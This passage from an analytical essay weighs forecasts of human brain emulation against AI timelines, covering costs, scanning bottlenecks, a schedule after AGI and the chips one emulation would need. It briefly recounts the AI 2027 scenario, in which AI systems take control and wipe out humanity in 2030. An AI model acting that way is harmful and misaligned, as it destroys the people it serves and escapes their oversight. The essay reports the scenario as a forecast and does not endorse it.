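The median date in the second row is five years later than the one based on Nordhaus's data, even though the newer data imply far more computing in the long run, with a median in 2100 roughly a trillion times higher. This is largely because the median date counts only successful runs. With Nordhaus's data, computing often levelled off before it could support a demanding emulation, so those runs were not counted. With the newer data, many of them succeeded, but late, which made the median later. Progress in the next few decades was also somewhat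 slower with the newer data, which cut the chance of emulation before 2040 from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

Once the failures are included, the newer version gives a 40 per cent chance of emulation by 2064, compared with about 29 per cent in the older version, which never reaches 50 per cent. Comparing only the two medians would wrongly suggest that the older version is more optimistic about the middle of the century.

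### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, welcomed the earlier version of the model but called its price curve "crazy implausible". The curve is S-shaped, so the price of computing eventually stops falling, which happened by about 2040 in the runs he saw. In the runs that fail, growing a brain in a womb remains cheaper forever than computing the same mental states on a factory-built machine. Hanson could believe that progress would slow down, but not that it would stop while machines still cost far more than brains, which themselves seem far from the best possible design.

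Sandberg says that nobody should treat the model's failure rate of 20 or 51 per cent as a serious limit on the probability of emulation, and he seems right. The model's 90 per cent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude, so past prices are almost no guide to where the curve flattens.

The pure exponential version removes the floor, so every run eventually succeeds, but the median date is later, at 2115. This is because a single exponential fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster progress after 2000. A better-fitting curve without a floor might give an earlier date than either of Sandberg's main versions.

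Hanson also objected that the budget for an emulation project never grows in Sandberg's model. This probably matters more now than it did in 2014, because Sandberg's largest budget was $1 billion and companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. A budget a thousand times larger buys as much extra computing power as ten halvings in price, which would take about 20 years if prices halve every two years. On the other hand, Sandberg's budget pays only for the computer. The model puts no limit on spending for scanning and ignores the cost of electricity, although in some runs a single emulation would need more power than the world generated at the time.

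### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024 for *What are memories made of?*, published in *PLOS One*. Respondents gave separate dates for a worm, a mouse and a human, stating when they would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody had emulated at least one. The medians were as follows:

| Species | 10 per cent confident | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
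|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look, because respondents had to pick the nearest year from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. A respondent who expected a human emulation in 2112 and one who expected it in 2135 would both have chosen 2125.

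The survey counted a digital brain as an emulation only if it reproduced the internal causes of the original animal's behaviour so closely that nobody could tell its responses from the animal's. This standard is close to the individual level of success, the level needed for deliberation by specific, trusted people.

Separate questions asked whether such an emulation is possible in theory. Respondents imagined that researchers had perfectly preserved an animal's brain, using chemical fixation followed by cold storage, and had mapped its structure. The researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species. The median probability that an emulation could then reproduce the original's long-term memories was 40 per cent. It rose to 62 per cent if the researchers had also recorded from that animal's own brain cells while it was alive. Both questions were about animals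 in general, and neither asked whether anyone would build the emulation.

Respondents probably disagreed more than the median suggests. On the easier question of whether the preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, the median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that the brain stores memories mainly in its connections and the strengths of its synapses, but respondents disagreed about how much molecular detail a scan would have to capture.

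The dates and the probabilities are also hard to reconcile. The median answers gave a 90 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2200, but only a 62 per cent chance that emulation was possible in theory with a complete map and recordings from the same animal. The two medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have been counting on better data than the survey described. It seems likelier that many assumed emulation was possible when they chose their dates. Some described their answers in the comments as "wild speculation".

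The sample was small and not very representative. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed about 4,100 working addresses and got replies from 7.6 per cent. Of these respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Only 230 finished the survey, and the questions about dates came near the end. The researchers described the survey in the invitation only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the number of emulation enthusiasts who signed up. But few respondents are likely to work on mapping whole brains, so they may know little about how fast the cost of mapping is falling.

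Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed in their preprint that CryoDAO, an organisation that supports research on preserving bodies and brains, funded the study with a grant, and that two of the three authors hold posts at brain-preservation organisations. They might welcome a high probability for preserved brains, but it is hard to see what they would gain from a date of 2125.

### Schons's costed estimate

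Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Unlike the ranges above, his extends only later from the forecast date, because the late 2040s assumes generous funding and no major setbacks. The range for a human emulation runs to the 2090s, so comparing the late 2040s with Sandberg's median makes the two forecasts look further apart than they are.

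In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) bases his dates on researchers starting with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, probably a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. He estimates that with about $100 million, they could build a well-tested emulation of it in three to eight years. Emulating larger brains would then depend on automating the proofreading of wiring maps and on showing that a model can predict what neurons do from their structure. He thinks models would have to work from structure because recording every neuron in a living human brain is centuries away, if it is possible at all.

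A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons reasons that a thousandfold cost reduction would take roughly 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, and could take less than ten if costs fall as fast as those of DNA sequencing did. Starting from a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s, the slower pace would put a human emulation in the mid-2050s. His forecast of the late 2040s is still consistent with that pace if the human project can spend more. With $30 billion, or 30 times the mouse budget, the cost per neuron would have to fall only fortyfold by then, or halve about every two and a half years.

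Funding is a bigger problem. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, the fly project would use up more than three years of the whole field's funding, and the mouse project more than 30. General neuroscience funding will pay for some of the work. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Even if the programme keeps to that schedule, it would leave very little time to map a whole mouse brain, model it and test the model by the mid-2030s.

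Schons's budget for the fly also leaves out the item that matters most for deliberation, the experiments still needed to model how synapses grow and disappear. He allots about $1 million to a first detailed wiring map, $75 million to recording and mapping 50 animals, $10 million to a virtual body and some experiments on brain chemistry, and the rest to a reserve. He gives no figure for the synapse experiments because the uncertainty is too great, and he also gives none for the remaining work on hormones and similar chemical signals. His dates therefore don't include a worked-out estimate of the time needed to build an emulation that can learn for years.

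The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly puts a human emulation "a few decades away". This is not independent support, because one of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report that Schons led.

### Computers are no longer the main obstacle

Sandberg's model assumed that hardware would usually be the last requirement to be met, and of its assumptions this one has held up worst. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance (2025)*, a summary of the report that Schons led, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Schons leaves hardware off his own list of necessary research programmes because he expects demand for AI to pay for it.

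Researchers have had the wiring map and enough computing power for at least a simple emulation of the worm *C. elegans* for about 40 years, but there still isn't one. The worm has about 300 neurons, and a single chip from the 1980s could have simulated about 2,000 simple neurons. Sandberg pointed out in 2014 that if hardware were the obstacle, researchers would emulate small animals first, giving everyone plenty of warning before human emulation arrived. If neuroscience were the obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress. The evidence since 2014 better fits the view that neuroscience is the obstacle.

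One could update the model by setting the hardware date to the present. Arrival would then depend only on scanning and neuroscience. The median would move earlier but become less informative, because it would rely more on the neuroscience date, which Sandberg thought nobody could really estimate. People can't identify comparable projects to learn from until they know what kind of problem the neuroscience is, and by then the comparison comes too late to help.

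The scanning assumptions are also out of date. If research was equally likely to begin in any of the 30 years after 2014, then in 40 per cent of the runs an industrial effort to scan whole human brains was under way by 2026, but no such effort exists. This makes the forecast later, while cheap computing makes it earlier, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, built four scenarios around two uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists by 2063. The forecast depended on one of those uncertainties, whether engineers could develop tiny probes that gather data throughout a living brain. Such probes have not appeared, and current plans for human emulation mostly try to do without these recordings.

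*The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews a 2014 collection of essays by neuroscientists and concludes that the field is very bad at predicting exponential technology. This is a reason to widen the range of forecasts in both directions. The cost of mapping neurons has fallen faster than many people expected, while emulating even a worm has taken far longer.

### Why the dates differ

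| Forecast | What has to exist | Funding | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | A working model at whatever level of detail proves necessary | Up to $1 billion for the computer, no limit on scanning | 2064, if ever | 2053 to 2080 for the middle half |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | A copy that behaves exactly as its original would | Not specified | 2125 | 2075 to 2200, from 10 to 90 per cent confidence |
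| Metaculus, 2025 | A human brain emulated "in full" | Not specified | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
| Schons, 2026 | A generic human brain | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s, if all goes well | Up to 50 years later |

The third row comes from Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), a question on a public forecasting website that 173 people had answered by October 2025. The question allows for help from AI, so the forecast is only partly about what neuroscience would achieve without it.

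Much of the difference arises because Schons forecast the emulation of a generic brain, while the neuroscientists forecast a copy that behaves just like one individual. They also disagree about small animals. Schons thinks that with enough money researchers could emulate a fly by the early 2030s, but the median neuroscientist did not expect an emulation of even a worm, which has far fewer neurons, until 2045.

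Different assumptions about funding explain much of the remaining gap between the forecasts. Schons describes what a well-funded programme could do, while the respondents were probably predicting what would happen, including the possibility that nobody pays for one. If nobody provides the tens of billions needed, a date closer to the neuroscientists' seems more realistic than his, although that would be little evidence of how hard emulation is.

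### How often emulation would come first

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The emulation forecasts all imply almost no chance of a human emulation by then or for several years afterwards. In Sandberg's model, the only one with a figure for an early date, the chance of a human emulation before 2040 is about 2 per cent.

Emulation has a real chance of coming first only if AI progress is slow. The LEAP experts gave the slowest prominent forecast, with a median date for AGI of 2050 if it arrives this century. If one interpolates between the published percentiles and treats the AGI and emulation dates as independent, human emulation has about a one-in-three chance of arriving this century and before AGI using Sandberg's dates, and about a one-in-ten chance using the neuroscientists' dates.

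The panel's record on short-range questions makes it hard to justify relying on the panel alone. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that the panel is right, and otherwise expects AGI by 2035. The chance that emulation comes first would then be about 7 per cent with Sandberg's dates and about 2 per cent with the neuroscientists'. Forecasters on Metaculus give similar probabilities. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) shows a 1 per cent chance that emulation will be the first kind of human-level digital intelligence, and a related question shows the same chance that mind uploading will come before AGI.

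These percentages probably overstate the chance that emulations could deliberate in time, because they are for the arrival of the first emulation, before anyone has checked it or given it time to think. They are also calculated as if the dates were independent, although a war or an economic collapse that delayed AI would probably delay neuroscience too.

If Schons's optimistic date and the AI panel's forecast are both right, a human emulation in the late 2040s has roughly a 60 per cent chance of arriving before AGI. But someone would have to fund the work during the 2030s, when a mouse emulation might be the only result so far. The human emulation would also be a generic brain that someone still had to raise. At human speed, that would take until the late 2060s, by which time the panel thinks AGI will more likely than not have arrived.

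## How far advanced AI could shorten the wait

A human emulation is unlikely to arrive before transformative AI, so its best chance of arriving in time is soon afterwards, with AI doing much of the work. The condition for deliberating in time is then b + C + D/s ≤ g, where b is the time needed to build an emulation once transformative AI exists. Published views imply that b is between about half a year and a decade. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the work is thinking, which AI can speed up enormously, and how much is waiting for chemicals, cells and machines.

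### Work that more intelligence removes

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, so AI could help simply by adding labour. Many copies of a capable AI could design experiments, fit models to the results and write better simulation software. They could also trace neurons through images of brain tissue, the task where AI has already helped most.

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, LessWrong writer djbinder estimates that efficient tracing software needs about a thousand arithmetic operations per voxel. A human brain at this resolution has about 10²¹ voxels, so tracing it takes 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 3 × 10²² a year, so about 33 of them could trace a human brain in a year, for roughly $600,000 in rent. Storing the compressed images in the cloud for that year would cost about $2.4 billion.

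The low figure for tracing assumes that nobody has to check the results. Checking a human brain traced with PATHFINDER, Google's tracing tool, would still take something like ten million working years, or 20 billion hours. If AI systems did that checking at human speed for a dollar an hour, it would cost $20 billion, twice djbinder's budget for an entire emulation project. AI would have to make the tracing far more accurate as well as replace the people who correct it.

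Estimates for a mouse brain map show that faster analysis would leave imaging as a large share of the cost. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the map to take up to 17 years, with proofreading costing far more than imaging. PATHFINDER's eightyfold cut would lower the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as imaging. After that, even perfect tracing software would save less than half of the remaining cost.

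Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is 70 to 200 times cheaper than the 2023 estimate but only about three times faster. Some of the saving comes from expansion microscopy and protein barcodes, which depend little on AI. The gains from AI that neuroscientists had shown by 2026 were also mostly reductions in cost, through image analysis. The laboratory work behind the male fly and zebrafish maps remained slow.

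### Work that waits for chemistry, equipment and cells

Preparing brain tissue for expansion microscopy is mostly waiting. Workers or robots would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block soaks in gel for about 12 hours, spends four hours in chemicals that unfold its proteins, swells in water for two hours, then goes through a second 12-hour round of gel and swelling. Staining takes about four hours a round and imaging about six and a half. These steps add up to about 41 hours, although djbinder allows four to five days for each block.

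Thousands of blocks can be prepared at once, so a larger laboratory finishes sooner. But djbinder estimates that preparing a whole brain would take at least several weeks, however much equipment a project buys. The laboratory need not be enormous. djbinder drafted the cost appendices with the AI model Claude and calls them rough. One gives the width of an expanded block as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block expanded to sixteen times its width would be 1.6 centimetres across. At that size, the 6,500 or so blocks in preparation at any moment during a one-year scan would fill about 26 litres, a thousandth of the appendix's estimate.

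Microscopes are a more serious limit. Scanning a human brain once in a year would take about 16,000 fast microscopes of a type nobody has built yet, and scanning it in three months would take 64,000. Factories make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Parts would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope, or $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion for 64,000. The design is fairly simple, so djbinder expects the supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages to be a bigger obstacle than assembly. Staining for 20 proteins would quadruple the work, so 64,000 microscopes would need a year.

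djbinder is sceptical that an AI could invent a better way to scan, but admits to not having tried very hard to think of one. A person's wiring is roughly two petabytes of information, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres in features about 15 nanometres wide. Reading it from a living brain would require a signal that carries all that information out without damaging the tissue, and nobody knows of one. X-ray imaging can resolve fixed tissue to about 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far only in pieces tens of microns across, and at that speed a human brain would take millions of years. Another method turns connections into DNA sequences that a machine can read, but a virus would first have to reach all 86 billion neurons while the person was alive.

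These arguments rest on known physics and current instruments, and they are stronger against scanning a living brain than against faster ways of scanning a dead one. X-ray imaging, for instance, might improve a great deal with a few years of expert attention.

Experiments on living cells would also take time. To learn how synapses change, researchers would grow neurons from stem cells, and these neurons take one to three months to develop working synapses. A project can grow millions of neurons at once, but if the results of one batch determine what to test in the next, the batches have to run one after another. Better experimental design reduces the number of batches, but not the time each one takes to mature.

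### A schedule after AGI

djbinder's estimate of b assumes that AI has removed every delay except the physical ones. Three stages remain.

| Stage | Best case | Slower case | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how synapses change | 3 months | 12 months | Each batch of neurons has to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with living mice | 2 months | 4 months | Every correction may require another scan |
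| Scan a human brain and build the model | 2 months | 4 months | Tissue chemistry and the number of microscopes |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months | |

The stages mostly have to happen in order. A useful mouse emulation requires the first results on learning, and nobody should destroy a human brain until a mouse emulation has worked. Some work can overlap, since factories could build the microscopes while the neurons mature. djbinder therefore puts the best case at roughly six months, with about $10 billion of equipment to speed up the final scan.

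In the best case, AI works out most of the learning rules by simulation, and the project needs only two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to test them. If simulation isn't good enough, the project needs three or four batches and six to twelve months. djbinder thinks the whole project could easily take more than a year, and the memo's summary puts emulation "several years after AGI, but probably not several months after". The three stages don't add up to several years, so that estimate presumably allows for failures.

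Allowing for failures seems right, because they can cause long delays when the stages depend on one another. Suppose the first stage takes three months and the mouse emulation fails two months later because a learning rule was wrong. The project then needs a new batch of neurons, which takes one to three months, and another two months with a mouse. Even if nothing else fails, the human scan finishes in month 10 to 12 instead of month 7. If a fault first appears in the human emulation, the project needs another scan, which kills another volunteer. A cautious project might test a monkey before a human, which would add another stage.

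The best case is also optimistic about what the mouse stage can show. A mouse emulation that runs a maze well after two months is little evidence of how a human emulation would behave after 30 years. Long tests belong to C, and djbinder's schedule ends when the first human emulation runs. The schedule also allows no time for finding volunteers or getting legal approval, and Schons lists the ethical questions around human brain tissue among the things that slow this work.

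A deliberating panel would also add to the time. djbinder expects a project to work out the learning rules roughly once, but it would have to scan each person's brain separately. With the same microscopes, each additional person would take another two to four months, so ten different people would take 20 to 40 months if scanned one after another. Copying one person ten times would be much quicker, but the copies would all have the same upbringing.

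### How many measurements the learning rules need

The least certain part of the estimate is the number of experiments on neurons in dishes. Each experiment shows a neuron at only one moment.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Automated culture systems | Cost over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | About $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | 50 | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
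| 10 billion | 600,000 | 50,000 | $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion |

A million measurements would cost far less than the human scan, but a hundred million would roughly double djbinder's $10 billion budget, which pays mainly for scanning. A hundred million would also take nearly a year with five hundred culture systems. Those systems have enough wells for about 19 million neurons, so the measurements would fill them more than five times, with a two-month wait for each batch. Finishing in two batches would require about 1,300 systems.

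Existing research gives only loose guidance on which row applies. Neuroscientists used about a hundred recordings to work out the classic rule for one type of synapse, in which the order and timing of two neurons' signals determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. Detailed models of a single chemical signalling pathway have taken a thousand to ten thousand measurements. Nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron.

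The human brain has somewhere between 100 and 1,000 types of neuron. As a rough calculation, suppose every pairing of a sending type with a receiving type needs its own hundred recordings. That makes 10,000 pairings and a million recordings for 100 types, or a million pairings and a hundred million recordings for 1,000 types. Many types never connect, which would lower both totals. But a timing rule covers only one kind of change, so measuring other kinds would take more recordings. Repeating every measurement under ten conditions, such as different hormone levels, would raise the totals tenfold.

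So it matters a great deal how varied neurons are. A contributor to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of one proposed uploading project, describes neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's hypothesis that the brain has only a few hundred cell types, that each type behaves in roughly the same way at every synapse, and that a cell's shape reveals its type. If so, a project could manage with fewer measurements and little staining. The contributor disagrees, and thinks a scan would have to measure the density of dozens of membrane proteins all over each neuron. At four to six proteins a pass, three dozen proteins would take six to nine passes, or 18 to 27 months with 64,000 microscopes. At the upper end, the scan alone would take longer than djbinder's entire slower schedule.

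Instead of running experiments in dishes, researchers could use a computer to simulate how the molecules in a dendritic spine, the tiny bulge on a neuron where a synapse usually sits, respond to a signal. A 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues followed about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds and used about 2,400 hours of processor-core time. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecule. Scaling up from that simulation, djbinder estimates that one useful simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million on current chips, compared with $30 to $100 for a physical experiment.

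Simulation compares somewhat better than that, because it records every molecule at every moment, and one run might replace 10 to 100 experiments. Even if one run replaced 100, the 10,000 runs needed to replace a million experiments would cost $200 million to $20 billion. The experiments would cost about $100 million, so for now they are cheaper.

Better AI could reverse this. It can reduce the number of physical experiments by choosing the most informative ones, but it can't make each one much cheaper. With simulations, it could reduce both the number of runs and the cost of each, for example by finding simpler equations that give the same results as tracking every molecule. A thousandfold improvement would bring the cost of the 10,000 runs down to between $200,000 and $20 million. djbinder would still want at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulated rules, so the first stage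 could not be much shorter than the time one batch takes to mature.

### How much faster biology could go

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of brain emulation enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. If a project would take 20 years without AI, and AI makes nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster, that work shrinks from 18 years to about two months. The other two years remain, so the whole project goes about nine times faster. Failures also compound. If each of 24 steps has a 95 per cent chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is only 29 per cent.

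Schons adds that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, acquired over years of handling tissue and equipment, and that an AI can't get it from published papers. This argument is convincing for the AI that existed when he wrote, but weaker for an AI that could supervise thousands of robots and learn from all their mistakes at once, although somebody would have to build the robots. djbinder accepts Schons's forecast for a world without AGI and still expects emulation within a year or a few years of AGI, so they may disagree more about how capable the AI would be than about biology.

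Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more optimistic about biology in general. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, counted from when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that neuroscience is among the fields he expects AI to transform.

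This is roughly a tenfold speed-up, and it can be applied to the forecasts of emulation without AI.

| Forecast without AI | Years left from 2026 | Years left at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, late 2040s | About 22 | About 2 |
| Sandberg's median, 2064 | 38 | About 4 |
| Neuroscientists' median, 2125 | 99 | About 10 |

Amodei's prediction, which many biologists would consider extremely optimistic, implies a longer wait than djbinder's schedule does. Part of the difference may be that biology and medicine include clinical trials and other slow work that an emulation project would avoid. A project with a single goal and $10 billion might also go faster than the field as a whole. But Amodei's essay suggests that the first years, on which emulated deliberation would depend, would be the slowest. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of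 a hundred years in one.

The most specific dates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a superhuman AI researcher appears in August 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025) reports that an accompanying infographic shows brain uploading as an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. Uploading arrives 14 months after the superhuman AI researcher and ten months after superintelligence. That is close to djbinder's more realistic figure, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

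In the version of the story where the race to build AI continues, uploading comes too late to matter, because people probably lose their last chance to keep control of their future in December 2027. When AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030, robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the story is inconsistent. If people could cure ageing and upload their minds by 2029, he writes, they should also have had much better defences against a biological attack in 2030. His objection doesn't make uploading in 2028 any more or less likely, but it suggests that the infographic's dates had little influence on the story. The dates are better evidence of what some careful forecasters found conceivable than of how long the work would take.

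The more hopeful version of *AI 2027* doesn't help emulation much either. A committee votes in October 2027 to slow down and rebuild the leading AI in a form that people can understand. By February 2028 the company has a system better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Even in this version, the decision to put safety first delays the most capable AI by only a few months, which is less than any estimate of b.

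### Whether emulation would still come second

According to the forecasts made in late 2026, the interval between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence could last from a few months to about two years. Whether emulation could be developed in that time depends on b. The table assumes that work on emulation starts, fully funded, the day the superhuman AI researcher arrives, and that this AI is as good at neuroscience as at AI research.

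| Interval before superintelligence | b = 6 months | b = 12 months | b = 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as in *AI 2027* | Superintelligence first by 2 months | Superintelligence first by 8 months | Superintelligence first by 16 months |
| 12 months | Emulation first by 6 months | Both at the same time | Superintelligence first by 8 months |
| 24 months | Emulation first by 18 months | Emulation first by 12 months | Emulation first by 4 months |

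If checks took a year, only the case with the longest interval and the fastest schedule, out of these nine, would leave time for deliberation before superintelligence, and that time would be six calendar months.

The table's assumptions are generous to emulation. djbinder counts b from the arrival of AGI but relies on superintelligent AI to remove the delays that come from thinking. If only superintelligence could do that, emulation would arrive after superintelligence in all nine cases, by the whole length of b. A superhuman AI researcher might be able to run the project, but the skills that make it useful inside an AI company may not be the ones needed to keep a million blocks of tissue from tearing. The company that owned it would also probably want it to build the next AI instead.

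It would also be a mistake to combine the longest interval with the shortest b without asking why the interval was long. If AI progress slowed because some skills need data that take years to collect, the same shortage would probably slow neuroscience and lengthen b too. To get both a long interval and a short b, AI would have to become very good at biology and then stop improving for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to wait.

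Emulation could still be useful if it arrived after superintelligence, because superintelligence need not settle long-term values on the day it arrives. If a treaty or constitution became permanent five years after the first superhuman AI researcher, an emulation that took 20 months to build and a year to check would be ready a little over two years before the deadline. If building took four years, as Amodei's pace implies for Sandberg's median, the emulation would pass its last check just as the treaty or constitution became permanent.

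## Computing power and the speed of emulated thought

Suppose a constitution becomes permanent five years after the first superhuman AI researcher, and building and checking an emulation takes 32 of those 60 months. Emulated people then have 28 months to deliberate. They would live through about 12 years in that time if they ran at five times human speed, and more than 2,300 years if they ran at a thousand times human speed. The speed they could reach depends on how much computing an emulated brain needs and how quickly chips can pass its signals to one another.

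### The arithmetic of one emulation

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to emulate them at two levels of detail. The simpler version uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and gives each synapse a supply of neurotransmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. Each step of the emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond, so one second of the emulated person's life takes 10,000 steps.

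In the detailed version, each synapse takes about 8 arithmetic operations per step and each neuron about 345. With 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 steps a second, the synapses need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the neurons add about 2 per cent.

One emulation would need about 209,000 H100 chips to do its calculations, so the cluster of 100,000 that the AI company xAI had by 2025 would run one person at about half speed. The cluster's theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations a second would be enough for seven emulations if all of it were usable, but most of that capacity comes from circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, as AI models do. Spikes reach scattered synapses at irregular times, so an emulation has to use each chip's general-purpose circuits, which manage about 67 trillion operations a second. Fetching the data would take even more chips. djbinder calculates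 that reading every synapse's 16 bytes at every step would take nine million H100s.

Updating every synapse at every time step is nearly all unnecessary work. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so at almost every step no spike reaches a given synapse. Its state fades along a known curve, x(t) = x₀e^(−t/τ), where x₀ is the state after the last spike and τ sets how fast it fades. Suppose τ is 200 milliseconds and the next spike arrives after 300 milliseconds. A program that updates everything at every step takes 3,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds to calculate that the state has fallen to 22 per cent of its starting value. An "event-driven" program waits for the spike, then gets the same answer by using the formula once.

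Each of these updates takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons' voltages change continuously, so the program still has to update them at every step, and these voltage updates now make up about 95 per cent of the arithmetic.

| | Update everything at every step | Update synapses only when a spike arrives |
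|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The real saving would be less than 44-fold, because the program has to sort the spikes and deliver them to scattered places in memory. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the advantage shrinks in dense networks where neurons fire often. Their model also leaves out long-term plasticity, which an emulation needs to remember its conclusions and which roughly doubles the work. djbinder allows for both, stores most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, and estimates roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

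These figures assume that five compartments per neuron are enough, but nobody knows whether they are. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a network of simple spiking neurons, 10²² for a detailed electrical model with thousands of compartments per neuron, and 10²⁶ for a model that tracks proteins. At 10²² operations a second, one emulation would need about 150 million H100s. The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* put the world's entire stock at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If faithful emulation needed that much detail and nobody found a shortcut, computing power would again become the main obstacle.

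### Why memory sets the number of chips

An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but its state must stay in fast memory in case a spike arrives. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, or 2.7 million gigabytes. Learning roughly doubles this, because the emulation must also store a record of each synapse's recent activity. Storing most of the numbers in 16 bits reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so an emulation needs about 44,000 H100s, several times as many as the arithmetic requires.

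djbinder's lower estimates come from pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. The strengths of real synapses are very uneven, so most of them may contribute little. Moderate pruning would cut the data to about 2 petabytes and aggressive pruning to about 1, which gives his rounded range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain model, and it seems risky for an emulation that has to learn. A weak synapse may do little today but grow stronger as the person learns, and an emulation without it would lose that possibility.

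Newer chips have more fast memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which went on sale in 2025, has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100.

| Data to hold | H100s (80 GB) | Blackwell Ultra chips (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 petabytes, no pruning | 44,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 petabytes, moderate pruning | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 1 petabyte, aggressive pruning | 12,500 | 3,500 |

At least one existing supercomputer, El Capitan in the United States, is large enough on paper to hold one learning human brain without pruning. It has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a peak speed of more than 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, although its real speed would depend on how quickly its parts could exchange data.

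djbinder takes 20,000 H100s as the central case. At about $2 per chip per hour, running one person in real time would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

### A cheaper copy of the same mind

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the human brain does. That is hundreds of times less than djbinder's figure, and about 15 H100s could supply it.

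Carlsmith's question was about ability, though. A program could do everything a typical human brain can do without having a particular person's memories or changing its mind as that person would. The leaner program might reach its answers by different internal steps, making it a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

Engineers could try to distill an emulation into a small neural network. They would run the full emulation, record what it did, and train the network until its responses matched. The network could use the matrix circuits that an emulation leaves idle, so it might run very fast. Recordings of the spikes within each brain region would provide an enormous amount of training data. The emulation's words and actions alone would provide far less, and many different networks would fit them equally well.

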